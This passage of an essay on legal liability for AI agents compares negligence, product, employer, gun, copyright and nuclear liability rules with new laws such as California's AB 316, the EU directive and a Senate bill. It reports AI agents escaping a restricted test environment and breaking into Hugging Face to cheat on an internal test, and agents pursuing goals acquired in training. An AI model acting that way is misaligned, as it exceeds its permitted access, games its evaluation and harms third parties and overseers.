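The harm must also be foreseeable, but usually only the general kind of harm matters. The wholesaler doesn't have to show that the developer expected an attack on a coffee business, only that the developer could have expected its agents to break into websites. Many American courts also do not let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence, so the wholesaler might lose even against a careless developer if the court doesn't count its order records as property. This rule would not block a claim by a patient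 who was injured when an agent crashed a hospital's computers.

If the thief had ordered the break-in, the developer would argue that his crime broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the loss. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. A locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open can be liable for the burglary. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island where officers were supposed to be supervising them, and damaged a yacht. The yacht's owners said the officers had gone to bed. Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable, although the boys had made their own decisions. The case of an agent that leaves a test environment is rather similar, because a company was supposed to be keeping it in.

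### Defective products and unpaid employees

Product liability lets a victim sue a maker over a defect, and for some defects the maker is liable even if it was careful. If one bottle in a thousand leaves the factory cracked, the bottler pays for the injuries the crack causes. But if every bottle has the same dangerous shape, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

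AI models fit the second case better, since all copies of a model have the same parameters. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts should nevertheless treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like the crack. This would help victims, but it seems a stretch when the developer trained the model as it meant to.

The wholesaler would also have to persuade the court that an agent is a product. Courts have begun to accept this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

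The law is stricter with employers. If a waiter carelessly spills hot soup on a diner, the restaurant is liable even if it chose and trained him well. Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable in the same way if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. But this rule doesn't cover AI agents, because it depends on the employee having done wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach.

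Weil considers what would happen if the law gave AI systems such duties. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By analogy, OpenAI would be liable for agents that hack to pass its test, but probably not for agents that pursue their own goal, picked up in training. This would be strange, because the developer of the more dangerous kind of agent would owe less. Legislators who apply the employment rule to AI should probably leave out the exception for agents that pursue their own goals.

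Dickinson Wright takes the simpler view that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does." This is roughly true of contracts. If the café owner's agent orders 10,000 bags of coffee, she may well have to pay for them, because nearly every American state recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer. But neither the contract rule nor *Moffatt* shows that a careful user must pay for damage to a stranger. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, for example, usually isn't liable for the crash merely because the car is her tool.

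### Guns, video recorders and nuclear reactors

Courts and legislatures have already had to divide responsibility for several dual-use products, and they have done it in very different ways.

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance, one of the claims California now makes against OpenAI. Other cities brought similar suits. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's crimes. People can still sue over a defective gun, but if somebody fired it in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the sole legal cause of the injury.

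Congress wrote into law the premise that a maker is not responsible for harm a user freely chooses to cause. Ordinary tort law does not accept that premise. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected at the time that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even if others are liable too, and that no other industry had such immunity.

Under one of the Act's exceptions, a suit can go ahead if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and this helped cause the harm. Mexico relied on this exception when it sued American gun companies, alleging that they had made and sold guns knowing that drug cartels would get them. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed, and that knowing some dealers sell to traffickers and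 failing to stop them is not enough. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling left the exceptions in place. Families of the children killed at Sandy Hook had earlier persuaded Connecticut's highest court to let them sue over how the murderer's rifle was advertised, and the maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

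Copyright law has a similar rule for copying technology. Film studios sued Sony because some people used its video recorders to copy films illegally. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony because a recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, because Grokster had encouraged users to copy music and films illegally.

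Sony had no further contact with a recorder once it was sold, but the internet provider Cox kept serving some customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict, holding that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged the copying or offered a service tailored to it. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to also protect AI companies when users copy protected works. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason.

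An AI developer may well cite these cases, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) expect in *Operational Agency*. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. But the cases fit misuse much better than harm the user didn't ask for. A video recorder copies a film only when its owner tells it to, whereas nobody told these agents to copy anything. *Cox* is also about copyright, so it does not decide whether a company must take care to prevent injuries.

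Nuclear power has the opposite rule, under which the user always pays. Under international conventions that many countries have joined, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims can't sue the company that designed the reactor, even if a bad design caused the accident. Lawyers call this *channeling* liability to the operator. Suppliers wanted this protection because one accident could have bankrupted them. In return, victims know whom to sue, and the operator must carry insurance.

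In the American system, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays, so the effect is much the same. Above the first $500 million, the owners of all the country's reactors share the cost, up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

Nuclear law offers limited support for holding AI users responsible, because a nuclear operator is a very unusual user. It employs experts, needs a licence and has inspectors on site, so it is well placed both to prevent accidents and to pay for them. The café owner has none of these advantages. The developer of an agent that ordinary people use is more like the nuclear operator, and would be a better choice than the user if lawmakers wanted to channel liability to one party for harm the user didn't order.

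### New rules for AI

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Lawmakers have started to answer it in three quite different ways.

| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Who can be liable | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
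| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Mainly makers, including software developers | Software counts as a product, and some defects become easier to prove |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in the US Senate | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking law would reach some people who did not mean to hack |

AB 316 bars both the developer and the café owner from defending themselves against the wholesaler by arguing that the agent made its own decision. Without the law, they could argue that this decision broke the chain of causation, much as a burglar's decision might.

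But AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The wholesaler must still prove its case, and defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do, even though it can't argue that the AI caused the harm by itself. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI's autonomy protects the people behind it mainly by making foresight and intent hard to prove, and AB 316 leaves most of that protection in place. The law is most useful against a defendant that could have foreseen the harm but wants to blame the AI.

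The EU directive, which replaces a 1985 law, confirms that software, including AI, is a product. A victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. Judges must also consider how a product may change as it learns, and a developer can stay responsible for defects in the updates it controls.

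The directive also makes a maker liable to the victim for the full amount when a defect and somebody else's act together cause the damage. A developer therefore couldn't reduce an injured stranger's compensation by showing that the user had been careless, although it might recover some of the money from the user afterwards.

The wholesaler could not claim under the directive, because only human beings can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. A person could claim, for example, if an agent wiped the private photographs on her own computer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Governments can let makers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market, a defence that could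 matter a great deal for AI.

A companion proposal would have made it easier to sue AI users and developers for carelessness, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. So companies like the wholesaler still depend mostly on each country's ordinary law.

### Why hacking laws fit agents badly

If the thief orders his agent to break into a computer, prosecutors can charge him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main hacking law. It is much harder to charge anyone when an agent breaks in without orders, because the Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But prosecutors must be ready to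 prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the current law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. After several incidents, he argues, the next company is at least acting knowingly.

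Kajunju is right that repeated incidents make ignorance a poor excuse, but they show that a company knew of a risk, not that it knew of a particular break-in. A bus company knows that its drivers will eventually hit somebody, but it doesn't intend them to. Knowingly taking an unreasonable risk is recklessness, and the Act punishes reckless damage only after an intentional break-in. His argument therefore supports a negligence claim or a new law better than a charge under the current Act.

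Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (1 October 2026). The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it did. Other Republicans at the September hearing mostly emphasised competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.

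MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley said, before announcing the bill, that companies should be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Under the bill, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

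The test for operators, as MeriTalk describes it, is unclear because software can't be reckless in any ordinary legal sense. If the test requires that the operator was reckless, it would cover a company that ignored repeated alerts but not the café owner. If it requires only that the agent did something a reckless person might do, the café owner could be held responsible because she knowingly switched the agent on.

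All the leading companies test their models' hacking abilities, so the first half of the developer's test would exclude almost none of them. Liability would depend almost entirely on which safeguards are reasonable. Courts usually ask the same question in negligence cases, but Murphy wants executives to face prison if they get it wrong. Carelessness can already lead to criminal charges, and Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's car, was charged with negligent homicide. But prison is a severe penalty for breaching a standard that nobody has defined yet, and regulators would need to say more clearly what they expect before prosecutors could apply it fairly.

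### Strict liability or negligence

Weil argues that American law should treat developing frontier AI as one of the activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Those who carry out such activities must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. A company that uses explosives to demolish a building pays for the neighbours' broken windows, and someone who keeps a tiger pays if it bites a visitor.

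Weil's example was the Hugging Face intrusion. He wrote within days of OpenAI's announcement, and pointed out that the company had rules against such behaviour, training meant to make its models follow them, and a test environment with very restricted internet access. These precautions failed, though they were not obviously careless. In August, OpenAI disclosed earlier escapes, which weaken the example because they suggest Hugging Face might well have won a negligence case. Weil's general argument doesn't depend on this example.

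Under strict liability, victims would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. Strict liability would also leave the choice of precautions to the company, which knows much more than a court about where it can reduce risk most cheaply. Weil adds that most AI rules apply only once a company releases a product, whereas strict liability would also cover internal tests like OpenAI's.

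The category fits AI awkwardly in some ways. Judges normally keep it for activities that carry a serious risk of physical harm and are not in common use. Most of the damage AI agents have done so far has been to data, and millions of people use them. Only a few companies train frontier models, however, which is presumably why Weil's proposal concerns development. The risk is also less well understood than the risk of keeping a tiger, because nobody knows how often a new model will break into something.

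Herbosch argues for making specific adjustments to the existing rules rather than creating a new system. He says that people exaggerate how different AI is from other products, and that courts have solved similar problems before, such as when a patient dies after an operation and it is unclear whether the surgeon's mistake or the disease killed him. He also notes that some of the benefits of AI go to people who never pay for it. A developer that must pay for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may therefore hold back a product that would do more good than harm. Negligence rules avoid this because they do not hold a careful developer liable.

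Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think negligence claims will often fail because nobody can separate what the person contributed from what the AI did. They would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes for companies or whole industries. But causes are sometimes easier to trace for software than for people. Investigators could read the 70,000 messages the July agents sent one another, and few human conspirators leave such a large record. It was harder to decide what OpenAI should have done.

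Bills in Rhode Island and New York combine the two approaches. As Weil describes them, they apply when an AI system does something for which the law would hold a person liable. If the user, or a company that adapted the model, intended the harm or was careless, the ordinary rules apply to them. If neither was at fault, the developer pays, however careful it was. The thief and the office manager would each pay for their own break-ins, and the developer would pay for the café owner's.

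This seems better than making developers strictly liable for everything people do with their products, because it keeps users careful and still compensates the wholesaler. But if the user and the developer were both careless, both should pay. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to make sure they could always blame some small mistake on the customer.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

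Developers can also try to shift liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

The wholesaler never agreed to those terms, so they don't stop it from suing the provider. But if the café owner has paid the wholesaler, they may stop her from recovering the money from the provider. If she also promised to cover the provider's losses, she could end up paying the provider's share as well. The EU directive bars makers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but mostly leaves businesses free to divide the cost among themselves.

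Such a clause can be fair to a bank that has its own engineers and decides which accounts an agent can reach. It is much less fair to the café owner, who can neither negotiate the terms nor test the agent. It also makes her responsible even though she has less power to prevent the harm, so the contract could make her a moral crumple zone.

### When the user meant to do harm

The suits over Hugging Face concern a harm that nobody ordered. In other cases, a user clearly meant to kill people, and the victims say the developer should have stopped the user.

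On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. The province alleges, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that staff who reviewed the chats saw a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter continued with a second one. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

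Victims' families sued in California, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things, and claims one phone call could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

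The aiding and abetting claim looks the weakest. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Supreme Court required that a company want the crime to succeed, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. The claim that calling the police would have prevented the murders is also uncertain, since it depends on what they would have done with the information.

Negligence looks more promising because the province doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended harm. The law doesn't usually require people to report what strangers might do, but *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) made an exception. In that case, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and it isn't clear whether the shooter had named a victim. Still, a company whose staff have read the conversations and recommended a report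 is in a very different position from a gun maker that has never heard of the murderer.

OpenAI could also reply that the shooter broke its rules. It used this defence in an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed his misuse of the product. It pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and banned users from bypassing its safeguards.

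The terms-of-use defence has some legal basis. Makers are often not liable when people use a product in unforeseeable ways, and breaking a clear rule can count as the user's own fault. But a company usually bans a use because it expects some people to try it, so the ban is also evidence that the company foresaw the misuse. The defence is even weaker against the families in Tumbler Ridge, because the victims never agreed to any terms.

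How OpenAI enforced its rules matters more than the rules themselves. Closing the shooter's first account is evidence that the company took some care, but it also shows that the company knew this user was a problem. A court might ask how easily a banned user could open another account and whether OpenAI looked for one. If OpenAI had searched thoroughly and the shooter had hidden the second account well, the company would have a fairly good excuse for missing it.

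Florida is considering criminal charges as well as civil claims. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, prosecutors opened an investigation after reading the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors would probably have to show more than the chatbot's usefulness to a murderer, because maps and search engines can be useful to murderers too.

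### When there is nobody who can pay

Compensation works only if the defendant has enough money. Japanese law made TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, solely liable without limit for the 2011 accident, but it had required only ¥120 billion of cover for the plant. TEPCO has since paid more than ¥10 trillion, over eighty times as much. It could pay only because the government advanced the money and took control of the company.

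Weil wants frontier developers to carry insurance for the same reason, starting before they release a model. But he accepts that some risks can't be insured because they are too large or would affect too many customers at once. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies.

For uninsurable risks, Weil suggests punitive damages, a sum that courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. A developer whose agents caused a small loss but could easily have caused a catastrophe would pay extra for having risked it. The idea is clever because it charges the company while it can still pay, but American courts would have trouble estimating the chance of a disaster that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If an intrusion cost $1 million to clean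 up, punitive damages would usually stay below about $10 million, even if the company had risked causing billions of dollars in damage. Legislators might have to set such penalties themselves.

A lawsuit also needs a defendant. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI told it. Somebody running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server would have no reason to identify themselves. The victim could try to sue Z.ai, but would have to show that releasing the model caused the harm, and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A court might seize any money the agent held, as courts seize ships, but an agent that breaks into computers may not have any.

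Drivers who flee after an accident cause a similar problem. In Britain, every motor insurer contributes to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A levy on AI companies could compensate the wholesaler in the same way, though it would not help to find or deter the person who launched the agent.
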